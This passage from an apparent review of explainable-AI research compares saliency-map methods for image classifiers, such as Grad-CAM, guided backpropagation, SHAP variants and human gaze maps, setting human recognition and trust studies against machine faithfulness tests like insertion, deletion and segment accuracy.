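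Repeating the experiment with a vision transformer would restrict the shapes of the segments. A transformer that divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels works with 196 patches, so a 5% segment contains about ten. Thin shapes such as windmill blades would not fit this grid, so the researchers would have to cut the human and machine maps into the same square patches and show people those segments too.

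Vision-language models, which accept images and written questions, make it easier to give people and machines the same task. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether such models can combine local cues into a whole. In one comparison, three models and two people answered the same 60 questions under the same scoring rules. GLM-5V-Turbo was right on 28%, Qwen3.7-Plus on 30% and GPT-5.5 on 18%, against 67% for the people. In the wider test, the best model beat the human average on one family of questions, with 88% against 71%, but scored only 18% against 89% on another. The images are not saliency segments, and two people are a small sample. Researchers could still apply the method directly to the scene study by asking the model, as the participants were asked, whether a segment shows a lighthouse, and counting its errors for each kind of map.

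## Attribution methods ranked by people and by machine-run tests

The scene experiments compared only two attribution methods, and people and machine-run tests can easily rank two methods in the same order by chance. Other researchers have compared three or four methods at a time to see whether the one that scores best in a test run on the classifier also produces the segments that people recognise best.

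### Angry and happy faces

Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, had 62 crowd workers decide whether partly hidden faces looked angry or happy. The classifier was EmoPy, an open-source program that recognises emotions. The maps came from three methods that score single pixels:

- The plain gradient uses the gradient of the output at each pixel as that pixel's score.
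- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and divides it backwards, layer by layer, among the neurons that contributed to it.
- Guided backpropagation also computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back. Its maps mostly trace edges.

Each face appeared in ten steps, starting with 5% of its pixels visible and ending with 60%. At every step, participants chose "anger", "happiness" or "I don't know". Each person gave 300 responses, covering ten faces, three methods and ten steps. EmoPy classified the same masked faces.

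People recognised emotions best with guided backpropagation, followed by relevance propagation and then the plain gradient. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. With 6% to 15% visible, almost twice as many people gave an answer with guided backpropagation as with the plain gradient. With more than 45% visible, people recognised the emotion reliably with every method.

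EmoPy's segment accuracy gave no clear ranking of the methods. Its accuracy peaked with about 30% of the pixels visible, where it was higher than on whole faces, and fell irregularly as more pixels were hidden. The plain gradient, the worst method for people, sometimes gave EmoPy its best accuracy. Guided backpropagation seemed to have some advantage with 19% and 26% of the pixels visible, but at most segment sizes the methods did not differ significantly.

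People were less accurate than EmoPy with 6% of the pixels visible, but above 45% they made no mistakes, while EmoPy was right about 60% of the time. The answer format partly explains the result at 6%. People could answer "I don't know", which could not count as correct, and they did so in 1,197 of the 1,860 responses at that level. EmoPy always had to pick one of two emotions, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

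EmoPy's weakness limits what the study can show about classifiers in general. It was right on 59% of 114 whole faces, and because 69 of those faces were happy, a program that always answered "happiness" would have been right on 61%. A classifier that can barely tell the emotions apart on whole faces is poorly suited to testing which map best preserves the evidence, although Biessmann and Refiano call its performance competitive for this task and note that all three methods explained the same model. A better classifier might have produced a clear order, and that order might have matched the human one. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021) gives a shorter account of the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

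Biessmann and Refiano looked separately at the faces that EmoPy had misclassified. With 6% to 19% of the pixels visible, people tended to give the same wrong answer as EmoPy more often with guided backpropagation, whose maps were the easiest to use, than with the other methods. The researchers conclude that intuitive explanations can lead people to repeat a model's errors. Participants didn't see EmoPy's labels, so its errors could influence them only through the choice of visible pixels. Part of the effect may simply come from people saying "I don't know" less often, which gives them more chances to be wrong. With two emotions to choose from, every wrong answer about a misclassified face matches EmoPy's.

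### Food and animals

Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, ran a much larger test with a better classifier, a ResNet-50. They adapted Peek-a-boom, an online game in which one player uncovers parts of a picture and the other guesses what it shows. In their version, an attribution method chooses which parts to uncover. About 3,200 crowd workers looked at 300 photographs of food in 30 classes and 950 photographs of animals in 95 classes.

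A worker first saw the top-scoring 5% of a photograph and chose among the correct label, several wrong ones and "I don't know". After a wrong answer or an "I don't know", more of the photograph appeared. Workers could therefore eliminate labels between attempts, which probably raised the scores for every method. The researchers collected ten judgements for each combination of photograph and method. A method's score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of the image visible, so a high score means people recognised the content early.

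The four methods were Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image. A map with randomly ordered pixels served as a baseline. Lu and colleagues then gave the network two similar tests. In the keeping test, the network classified images with only the top-scoring pixels left, which amounts to measuring segment accuracy over a range of sizes. In the removal test, it classified images without those pixels, so a lower score is better.

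| Method | Food: people | Food: keeping | Food: removal | Animals: people | Animals: keeping | Animals: removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | .639 | .669 | .159 | .752 | .619 | .115 |
| Guided backpropagation | .469 | .340 | .060 | .696 | .311 | .048 |
| SmoothGrad | .425 | .265 | .072 | .592 | .294 | .054 |
| Plain gradient | .396 | .316 | .087 | .608 | .354 | .059 |
| Random | .334 | .136 | .140 | .354 | .137 | .137 |

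Grad-CAM ranked first by a clear margin both with people and in the keeping test. In the removal test, it ranked last of the four methods, and on food it ranked below even the random map.

Two more tests removed either the lowest-scoring or the highest-scoring pixels from photographs, retrained the network on the results, and measured its accuracy on unaltered photographs. The next table gives Spearman's ρ between each machine-run test and the human ranking, calculated from the overall scores of the four methods, excluding the random map.

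| Machine-run test | Food | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Removal | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Retraining without the lowest-scoring pixels | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Retraining without the highest-scoring pixels | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Counting the random map as a fifth method would raise every figure, but any useful test should rank a random map last. No test reproduced the human order exactly. The keeping test came closest and would have led to the right choice of method on both sets of photographs. This is the best evidence so far for using segment accuracy as a substitute for people, although it rests largely on one method that won clearly.

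The keeping test was much less reliable for the size of the differences between methods. On animals, people scored almost as high with guided backpropagation as with Grad-CAM (.696 against .752), but the network scored only half as high (.311 against .619). The network also did slightly better with the plain gradient than with guided backpropagation, whereas people did clearly worse.

Lu and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's lead to the shape of its highlights. Its coarse grid, 7 by 7 cells in this network, keeps the top-scoring pixels together in a few connected regions, while the other three methods score pixels individually and scatter the visible ones across the image. The researchers found the result somewhat surprising because guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad maps trace the outlines of objects more accurately. But the workers saw pieces of the photograph rather than maps, and a connected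 piece gives a person more useful information.

The study did not test this explanation directly. Grad-CAM differs from the other methods in both how it computes importance and how its highlights are distributed, so it may also have picked better places to highlight. A direct test would be to scatter Grad-CAM's highlights over the same object, or blur the gradient maps into connected patches, and repeat the game.

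When Lu and colleagues reduced the data from ten judgements per map to an average of 0.3, the order of the methods stayed the same on the food data. On the animal data, only SmoothGrad and the plain gradient changed places, and their scores were practically equal. The smaller animal test needs about 1,425 judgements, which would cost around 36 dollars in wages at the rate the researchers paid on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 cents per 20 judgements.

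### MorphoSHAP

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) presents a method that assigns importance to shapes instead of pixels. The method uses brightness to divide an image into connected, often nested shapes and estimates a Shapley value for each. A shape's Shapley value is its average effect on the class score when it is added to different selections of the other shapes.

The user study had 43 participants and used photographs from 150 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. It compared MorphoSHAP with Grad-CAM and two other Shapley methods: ShapBPT, whose regions follow the contours in the image, and PartitionSHAP, whose regions are rectangles. Participants saw a heatmap next to a photograph masked to show only MorphoSHAP's most important shape or an equally large area selected by another method. They chose among four classes and "Not sure". The machine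 scores below are averages over a ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network.

| Method | People naming the object | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | .685 | .253 |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | .876 | .126 |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | .792 | .175 |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | .847 | .280 |

People were most accurate with Grad-CAM, but it had the lowest insertion score of the four methods on each of the three networks. Across the four methods, the correlation (ρ) between human accuracy and insertion score is −0.4. For deletion score it is 0.4, but it falls to −0.2 with only the vision transformer's scores or only ConvNeXt-Tiny's.

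MorphoSHAP ranked first on both machine scores and second with people, behind Grad-CAM. The gap between them is small, about five answers if the study's 976 trials were evenly divided among the methods. Prabhakaran and colleagues report that accuracy differed significantly among the four methods and conclude that MorphoSHAP improves recognition over the baselines. This cannot be true for Grad-CAM, since its accuracy was higher. They also describe MorphoSHAP as the fastest method, with a median of 6.78 seconds per decision, but their test found no significant difference in decision times.

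The participants nevertheless preferred MorphoSHAP. After each naming task, they saw the whole photograph, its correct label and all four heatmaps, and picked the explanation they found clearest and most accurate. MorphoSHAP received 60.1% of the choices, ShapBPT 24.6% and Grad-CAM 15.2%. In the scene study, people's ratings had largely followed their performance. The results may differ because participants here could see the whole object and its name, so they could choose the heatmap that fitted the object most neatly, which is closer to judging plausibility than usefulness.

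MorphoSHAP's lead on the machine scores also calls for some caution, because Prabhakaran and colleagues add and remove whole shapes when they score their own method. Suppose an image has 20 shapes and the most important one covers 40% of it. The first step, one twentieth of the curve, then adds or removes 40% of the image, which raises the insertion score and lowers the deletion score. A method that works pixel by pixel changes only 5% of the image over the same part of the curve.

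The colour of the hidden areas also affects the score. In a check on 200 images, changing it from mid-grey to black lowered MorphoSHAP's insertion score from .875 to .786, a drop about as large as its lead over ShapBPT in the table.

### ConEx

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combines saliency maps with named concepts. A language model proposes visible attributes of a class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model finds them in example images. ConEx then computes where the classifier responds to each concept and how much the concept contributes to the prediction. On ImageNet and two other photo datasets, its maps had better insertion and deletion scores than eight established methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and RISE.

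The user study compared ConEx with ACE and MCD, two other methods that look for concepts automatically, and involved none of those eight. Fifty-eight participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and were asked to pick the matching concept from five candidates from the same class. They did not name a masked object or predict the classifier's answer, so the result does not show whether ConEx maps help people with either task. Matching is also easier when a method's five candidates look very different from one another, whether or not the classifier uses those concepts.

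The human and machine rankings can be compared for the three concept methods. The machine score comes from concept insertion, which reveals whole concepts to a ResNet-50 in order of importance.

| Method | Concept insertion | Correct matches by people | Concepts people found recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 51.20 | 72.13% | 70.48% |
| MCD | 48.16 | 34.32% | 62.28% |
| ACE | 44.89 | 58.47% | 49.51% |

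ConEx ranks first in every column, but the human ranking of ACE and MCD depends on the measure. People matched concepts far more accurately with ACE than with MCD, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028) that reverses the machine ranking. They found more of MCD's concepts recognisable, which agrees with the machine ranking, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.35).

The human ranking therefore matches the machine ranking for Elisha and colleagues' own method but not for the other two. With MorphoSHAP, even the top method differs between the two rankings, unless the human ranking is based on preference instead of accuracy. Both papers show that a new method can do well on both kinds of test. They don't show that one test predicts the other, because researchers may design a method to do well on both.

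### Why the rankings differ

People recognise objects largely by their shape, so the arrangement of the visible pixels matters to them. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist and colleagues showed people objects with broken outlines, made either of short lines that followed the contour or of dots. People recognised clearly more objects from the lines, because the direction of each line helped them join it to the next. This fits the ranking in both the face study and the food and animal study, where people did better with guided backpropagation, which traces edges, than with the more speckled plain gradient.

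Connected highlights are not enough if they cover the wrong parts of the image. XRAI also selects connected regions, but people in the scene experiments did badly when those regions were chair seats and table legs.

A network can classify images accurately even when they contain no recognisable shape. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) removed pixels from small photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, starting with the pixels the network needed least. With 5% of the pixels left, three convolutional networks were still 92% to 95% accurate, about the same as on whole photographs. Four people who tried to classify 100 of these images were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A saliency map that ranked pixels in this order would have excellent segment accuracy but almost no value in an image-focused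 task.

The remaining pixels were often useless to other networks too. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained the same way from different random starting values, reached only 25.8%. Segment accuracy can therefore depend on peculiarities of a single network. Carter and colleagues chose the pixels to keep the network confident, so their result is an extreme case. The food and animal study found much more agreement with ordinary attribution methods.

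Carter and colleagues also measured how much accuracy networks lose because masked images differ from their training images. They kept a random 5% of the pixels in each image. Networks trained on whole photographs classified these images with 10% accuracy, no better than chance. After training on images masked the same way, networks reached 50% to 54%, so the visible pixels contained useful information that the original networks could not use.

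The same problem may explain why Grad-CAM did so badly in the removal test. Removing its top-scoring pixels leaves one or more large holes in an otherwise normal photograph. Removing scattered pixels leaves small gaps across the whole photograph, which can disrupt the network even if the pixels were unimportant. Lu and colleagues likewise compare removing many pixels to adding noise. If so, Grad-CAM scores poorly in the removal test because its top-scoring pixels are connected, even though that connectedness helps people.

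Retraining on masked images makes them familiar to the network, but it also produces a different network from the one the maps explain. In the food and animal study, the test with retraining agreed with people no more closely than the simple keeping test did.

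## Maps made by people compared with maps made by networks

Researchers often judge saliency maps against human attention maps because they assume people know which parts of an image matter. If people do know, a human-made map should help another person at least as much as a machine-made one, and in the scene experiments it usually did. Earlier studies seemed to disagree. In one, people named objects sooner from pieces that a network had selected. In two others, networks did better with maps of human gaze than with their own saliency maps.

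### Objects uncovered piece by piece

In *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding* (2019), Zhang, Singh and colleagues used 300 ImageNet photographs of familiar things such as a kimono or a go-kart. They divided each photograph into 50 pieces made up of similar neighbouring pixels. Five crowd workers saw each photograph with its label and clicked on the pieces that helped them identify the object, starting with the most important. A statistical model then merged the five workers' choices into one ranking.

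The machine orders came from VGG19, Inception-V3 and Inception-ResNet-V2, three networks that had each classified every photograph correctly. SHAP, another method based on Shapley values, scored the pieces for each network.

A second group of 309 workers then played a guessing game. The pieces appeared one at a time in one of the four orders, and workers could type up to three guesses after each. Those who needed the fewest pieces earned a small bonus. After 25 pieces, the whole photograph appeared.

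| Order of the pieces | Pieces needed, easy photographs | Pieces needed, difficult photographs | Recognised within 5 pieces | Recognised in total (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.6 | 14.6 | 33 | 217 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 8.7 | 14.3 | 62 | 222 |
| Inception-V3 | 10.7 | 15.5 | 21 | 236 |
| VGG19 | 13.1 | 15.8 | 16 | 244 |

Only one of the three networks, Inception-ResNet-V2, produced a better order than people did. Its average lead on easy photographs was less than one piece, or about 2% of the image, and on difficult photographs the difference was not significant. The lead was much clearer at the start of the game. Workers recognised almost twice as many photographs within five pieces with its order as with the human order. The averages cover only photographs that workers recognised, so each row describes a slightly different set. Comparing the orders photograph by photograph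 gives a similar result. Workers needed fewer pieces with the network's order on 104 easy photographs and with the human order on 73. For difficult photographs, the counts were 26 and 25.

Zhang and colleagues looked at the photographs on which Inception-ResNet-V2 did much better and found that people had concentrated on the object and left out its context. For the kimono, people chose pieces of the garment, while the networks' maps also included the faces and hands of the women wearing it. A patch of patterned fabric could be a curtain or a cushion, but a face above it suggests clothing. The instructions had encouraged workers to include context, so they may not have realised how much they rely on it. They also knew the label, and nobody had told them that other people would have to guess the object from their choices.

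Context cannot be the whole explanation. VGG19 tended to put context first, and its order was the slowest of the four. Inception-V3 and Inception-ResNet-V2 agreed with people about equally closely. On easy photographs, 89% of Inception-V3's five top pieces and 87% of Inception-ResNet-V2's matched pieces that people had selected, yet only one of the two networks' orders beat the human one. A little context at the right moment probably helps, but the study did not vary the amount of context separately. Researchers could do so by replacing one early piece of the object in the human order with a piece of its surroundings.

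Some benchmarks remove context from human maps. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, asked ten people per image to draw a loop around the areas that explain the target object. The researchers then deleted everything outside the object's exact outline to correct for imprecise drawing. A saliency map that highlights the faces above a kimono would score lower on such a benchmark, even though those faces may enable a person to recognise the garment.

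### Paper cut-outs of everyday objects

In *Minimalistic Explanations*, Schuessler and Weiß (2019) ran a small pilot study with photographs of seven everyday objects. Inception-V3 labelled each photograph, and LIME selected the regions that supported the label. Four volunteers labelled the same photographs and marked the regions they considered most relevant. The researchers asked them, if in doubt, to choose regions whose removal would make the object much harder to identify. This instruction was much closer to the later guessing task than the instruction in the kimono study was. The researchers printed LIME's and the volunteers' selections and cut them out by hand.

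Fifteen of the twenty participants returned their questionnaires. Each participant saw one cut-out of each object, made by either a volunteer or LIME, and tried to name the object. They were right 75.6% of the time when the cut-out explained the correct label and 18.5% of the time when it explained a wrong one.

Schuessler and Weiß report only significant results, and these don't include a difference in recognition between human and machine cut-outs. This is weak evidence that people recognized objects equally well from both kinds. Fifteen people naming seven objects each gave 105 answers, or about 50 for each kind of cut-out, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

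Participants trusted the human cut-outs more than LIME's. After seeing the full photographs, they imagined that a classifier had produced each cut-out and rated how much they would trust that classifier with similar objects in future. The average rating was 3.83 for human cut-outs, 28% higher than the 2.99 for LIME's. The paper's abstract gives 79%, but that figure matches the difference between ratings for correct labels (3.89) and wrong labels (2.17).

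### Gaze on birds that look alike

The studies in which networks benefited from human maps used eye tracking. In *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification*, Rong, Xu and colleagues (2021) recorded 25 people with no special knowledge of birds as they looked at 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The procedure encouraged them to look at small differences:

1. A participant compared photographs of two similar species, such as a barn swallow and a tree swallow, for as long as they liked.
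2. A new photograph of one of the two species appeared for three seconds while the eye tracker recorded their gaze.
3. The participant chose the species.

Five people viewed each photograph. The researchers used existing descriptions of the birds to work out which of seven body parts differed most between the two species. In 84.4% of the photographs, participants looked longest at that part.

Rong and colleagues then compared the gaze maps with four kinds of saliency map computed from a ResNet-50, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. For each kind of map, they kept only the top-scoring pixels of every photograph, trained a new network on the masked photographs, and tested it on others masked the same way. With 5% of the pixels visible, the network trained on photographs masked using gaze maps was 81% accurate, compared with about 70% for those trained on photographs masked using saliency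 maps. Across all proportions of visible pixels, the gap was small, with an area under the accuracy curve of .716 for gaze and .706 for Grad-CAM.

The result shows that small gaze segments contain a lot of information about the species, but not that gaze is more faithful to the original ResNet-50, because a different network classified the segments. In one example, people looked at white feathers on a black wing, while the ResNet-50 relied most on the bird's yellow head, so a faithful map of that network would highlight the head.

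The position of the gaze segments may also have helped the new network. Participants knew which two species they were comparing, and the 100 pairs stayed the same throughout. If people comparing one pair always looked at the wing, the position of a visible patch there would help identify the species, regardless of what the patch showed. The researchers could check this by training a network on the masks alone, with the visible area painted grey.

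Where people look in a photograph depends on what they are comparing it with. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) uses the same gaze data to study convolutional networks, vision transformers and a newer type of network called Mamba. It notes that people look at precise features when the two birds being compared are very similar, but spread their gaze more widely when they are not. The same photograph can therefore produce a different human map when it is paired with another species.

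### Human gaze scores higher than a detector's own maps

An object detector locates every object of certain types in an image, such as all the cars in a street. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained two detectors, Yolo-v5s and Faster R-CNN, on photographs of traffic. They recorded the gaze of 49 people searching for vehicles in 160 of these photographs, and of 27 people searching in another 160. They calculated insertion and deletion scores for the gaze maps as if the detectors had produced them.

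The gaze maps did better than the detectors' saliency maps on insertion in most cases, although the participants knew nothing about the detectors. They also did better on deletion for Yolo-v5s. Two of the saliency methods seemed to do better than the gaze maps on deletion for Faster R-CNN, but Liu and colleagues distrust that result because fragmented maps can distort the score.

The two methods were the researchers' own, FullGrad-CAM and FullGrad-CAM++. Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients discards the information about where in the image they were high. That matters when a street contains several cars. FullGrad-CAM keeps each cell's own gradient:

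$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k\Big),$$

where $y$ is the score of one detected object and $\odot$ multiplies the two grids cell by cell. The maps of all the detected objects are then added together.

A human map can beat these maps on the insertion test because the test scores a ranking of pixels the same way whatever its source. Suppose a detector reports a car only when most of it is visible. Someone searching for vehicles looks straight at the car, so adding pixels in the order given by the gaze map reveals the whole car within a few steps. If the detector's own map scatters its highest scores over the car, the road and some trees, the car takes longer to appear in full and the score rises later.

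A high insertion score shows that the regions a map highlights are enough to restore the network's output, but it doesn't prove that the map describes the network's calculations. If a ranking based on the gaze of people who have never seen the detector restores its output faster than the attribution method's ranking, the method has failed to put the most useful regions first. Liu and colleagues conclude that people and detectors may use similar information. The result also fits the weaker claim that both need to see the vehicles, and it leaves open whether they use the same features of a vehicle.

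The advantage may come partly from smoothness. The researchers had blurred the gaze maps, while the Faster R-CNN maps contained a grid pattern and the Yolo-v5s maps had very small highlights. The effect of blurring is visible in the researchers' own method, HAG-XAI, which adjusts a detector's maps until they resemble human gaze. It has only eight adjustable numbers, four for weighting positive and negative values and four for two blurring steps. The full method also rescales the map of each object so that large vehicles do not dominate.

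The next table shows the effect of blurring alone. The deletion score here measures how far the detector's output drops, so higher is better, unlike in the earlier studies. Similarity is the correlation with the gaze maps.

| Detector | Version | Insertion | Deletion | Similarity to gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yolo-v5s | Without the changes | .010 | .448 | .355 |
| | Blurring only | .081 | .561 | .668 |
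| | Full method | .084 | .566 | .691 |
| Faster R-CNN | Without the changes | .056 | .776 | .535 |
| | Blurring only | .132 | .669 | .640 |
| | Full method | .129 | .670 | .720 |

For Yolo-v5s, blurring alone produced about 95% of the improvement in insertion. For Faster R-CNN, blurring alone improved insertion slightly more than the full method did, but both lowered the deletion score. The full method learned how much to blur from human gaze, but it might have found a similar setting without human data. A useful control would choose the amount of blur that gives the best insertion score, then compare the resulting maps with the gaze maps again.

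Across individual photographs, a map's similarity to gaze was also a poor guide to its faithfulness, even for detectors. For the two FullGrad-CAM methods, the correlation between similarity to gaze and insertion score was .18 with Yolo-v5s and .09 with Faster R-CNN. There was no significant correlation with deletion score.

### More plausible and more trusted, but less faithful

Image classifiers gave the opposite result. Liu and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and Xception networks on 144 ImageNet photographs from 18 classes and found that human gaze maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM maps for both. A classifier does not have to locate the object and may use the background or a texture that people ignore.

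The gaze maps came from two tasks. In one, people named the object aloud as quickly as possible. In the other, they saw the label and typed an explanation of why the photograph showed that object, as if for a young child. The photographs and networks were the same for both tasks, but gaze maps from the explanation task were more faithful to both networks and more similar to their saliency maps. The researchers suggest that people naming an object look only at what they need to, while people explaining it look at everything relevant.

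When Liu and colleagues adjusted the classifiers' maps to resemble human gaze, the maps became more plausible but in most cases slightly less faithful. The exception was the insertion score for Xception, which improved. In Grad-CAM, evidence against the class lowers the map's values. The adjusted method learned to turn negative gradients into positive contributions because this brought the map closer to where people look, so a bright region can contain evidence for the class or against it.

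In the journal version, *Human attention guided explainable artificial intelligence for computer vision models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also report that the adjusted maps increased user trust for both detectors and classifiers. For classifiers, people therefore trusted the less faithful maps more. A developer who chose between attribution methods by asking users which maps they trust could choose the one that describes the classifier less accurately. People in the LIME study likewise trusted human cut-outs more, although those cut-outs had no demonstrated advantage in recognition.

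### Human maps as training material

Human maps can also be used to train networks. In *CYBORG*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell synthetic faces from real ones, penalising both wrong answers and large differences between the regions the network used and those people had marked. Networks with ordinary training did not perform as well, even with seven times as much data. Neither did networks trained with outlines of parts of the image in place of the human markings, so the benefit seems to depend on what people chose to mark.

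In the bird study, Rong and colleagues added close-up crops of the regions people looked at most to the training photographs, which raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 85.58% to 88.00%. As a control, they used Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients to select the crops, and accuracy reached 87.68% and 87.73%, respectively. Most of the gain came from adding close-ups, and selecting them by human gaze improved accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points over using the network's own maps.

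Gaze made a larger difference in a second design, which gave the network an extra copy of each photograph with the viewed areas brightened. Accuracy was 86.99% with gaze, 85.66% with Integrated Gradients and 85.04% with Grad-CAM. But this design needs a gaze map for every new image, so a person has to look at the image before the network can classify it. Most of the improvement on 1,083 chest X-rays also required a person to look at each image first. Close-ups raised accuracy from 70.97% to 71.86%, while adding the gaze of a radiologist reading the same scan as an input raised it to 74.42%.

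*Learning from human attention for attribute-assisted visual recognition* (2024) also collected gaze through a bird classification game and reports benefits for recognising similar species and species missing from the training data. *Eyes on Target* (2025) uses gaze to detect objects in video filmed from the wearer's point of view. It could use Rong and colleagues' gaze data only for tuning, because the data contain finished maps rather than individual eye movements.

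All these gains concern the network's accuracy. They are no evidence that people understand the resulting network or its saliency maps any better.

### Which contradictions disappear

The studies differ too much for a general comparison of human and machine maps to make much sense. The table sorts the studies by how people made their maps, who had to use the maps, and which images the study used.

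| Study | How people made the map | Who used it | Images | What worked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Clicked on pieces, knowing the label | People naming the object freely | 300 photographs of objects | One network's order, then the human order |
| Schuessler and Weiß | Marked regions essential for recognition | People naming the object freely | 7 everyday objects | No significant difference reported |
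| Müller and colleagues | Looked deliberately at relevant areas, or drew around them | People checking a class name | 60 scenes | Human maps overall, with Grad-CAM level indoors |
| Müller and colleagues | The same | The explained classifier | The same | Drawings on objects |
| Rong and colleagues | Looked at a bird to tell two species apart | New classifiers trained on masked images | 200 species of bird | Gaze |
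| Liu and colleagues | Looked for vehicles | The explained detectors | Traffic | Gaze in most tests |
| Liu and colleagues | Looked at an object to name or explain it | The explained classifiers | 144 photographs of objects | Grad-CAM methods |

The results mostly don't support the apparent paradox that people do better with machine maps while networks do better with human maps. In the kimono study, people were slower with the orders produced by two of the three networks than with the human order. In the traffic study's companion test on classifiers, the networks did better with their own maps.

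The kimono study and the scene study also conflict less than they seem to. In the kimono study, people had to name an object out of all possible objects, and context can narrow the choice. In the stricter version of the scene study, they only had to tell a lighthouse from a windmill, or an office from a dining room. A good view of the building is enough to tell a lighthouse from a windmill. For the rooms, the human maps already included plenty of the surroundings, because gaze and drawing had captured several things in the room.

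The disagreement over gaze is harder to settle. Gaze segments worked very well for the networks in the bird study but badly for the one in the scene study. Müller and colleagues offer two reasons: the bird study trained new networks on masked images, and its participants looked at one small feature, so the gaze segments were less fragmented. They also suggest that gaze worked well in the traffic study because its maps had no sharp edges. This is doubtful, since the insertion test reveals pixels step by step, which creates sharp edges whatever the original map looked like. Gaze on several vehicles also forms separate patches, yet the detectors still worked well.

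Researchers could separate the effects of retraining and focused gaze by testing the original ResNet-50, without retraining it, on the 5% segments from the public bird gaze maps. If the model were much less accurate on these than on Grad-CAM segments, retraining would explain most of the difference between the two studies. If it were still more accurate on the gaze segments, focused gaze would be the more likely explanation.

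## Maps shown to people who check a classifier's labels

In the experiments so far, the map determined which part of an image people could see. A radiologist who uses a classifier sees the whole scan and the classifier's label, with the map as an extra, and has to decide whether to accept the label. A useful map would lead people to accept more of the correct labels, fewer of the incorrect ones, or both.

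### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 lay participants and a ResNet-34, which classifies 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly. About half of the participants worked with photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the others with Stanford Dogs, a subset of 120 dog breeds. Each participant saw a photograph, the network's label and its confidence score, which is the probability it gives that label. They then answered whether the label was correct. The researchers compared five conditions, with at least 30 people in each:

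- The confidence score alone.
- The score and a Grad-CAM map.
- The score and a map from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the small area that gives the class its highest score.
- The score and a map from a salient-object detector. This separate program highlights the most conspicuous object and has no access to the ResNet-34.
- The score and three examples, which were the training photographs of the predicted class most similar to the image according to the network's own features.

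Before each question, everyone read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three random photographs of it. So even people in the first condition knew roughly what a lorikeet looks like, and the last condition measures what similar photographs add to random ones.

Each participant answered five practice questions with feedback and then 40 without. Ten of the 40 were hidden attention checks with obvious answers. The researchers excluded anyone who missed one of these checks on ImageNet or more than two on dogs, and analysed everyone else's answers to the other 30 questions.

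For each dataset, the researchers used 150 photographs that the network had classified correctly, 150 that it had misclassified, and 150 adversarial images. An adversarial image has small pixel changes that people barely notice but that make the network misclassify it. Participants did not know that the set included adversarial images. The network's label was wrong for two-thirds of the images, so a participant who rejected every label would have been about 67% accurate.

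In the table, accuracy covers all the images, while the shares of accepted labels cover only the ordinary photographs.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels accepted | Dogs: accuracy | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 85.6% | 39.2% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
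| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 89.1% | 40.6% | 60.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 86.7% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 83.8% | 39.6% | 61.7% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
| Three examples | 76.1% | 89.3% | 36.7% | 57.2% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

On ImageNet, the maps made almost no difference. People did about as well with the salient-object detector as with Grad-CAM, so they gained nothing measurable from Grad-CAM's information about the classifier. They did best with the three examples, significantly better than with Grad-CAM or the detector, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report a significant advantage over the confidence score alone.

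On dog images, every group was less accurate than someone who rejected every label would have been. People shown the examples or Extremal Perturbation maps were significantly less accurate than people shown only the confidence score. People shown Grad-CAM maps were one percentage point less accurate than the confidence-only group, but this difference was not significant.

### More agreement, right or wrong

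For the dogs, the explanations led people to accept more wrong labels, as the columns for accepted labels show. Compared with the confidence score alone, the three examples led people to accept 4 percentage points more of the right labels but 9 points more of the wrong ones. Extremal Perturbation had much the same effect. Grad-CAM raised acceptance of both right and wrong labels by 2 to 3 points, so people agreed slightly more often without getting better at spotting mistakes.

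The researchers looked at individual photographs to find out why. When the network mistook an Eskimo dog for a malamute, the most similar malamutes looked almost the same as the dog in the picture. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation often highlighted the whole face, which seems a sensible area to highlight whichever breed is correct. The salient-object detector sometimes highlighted irrelevant areas, and people shown its maps rejected more labels, which happened to help them when the label was wrong.

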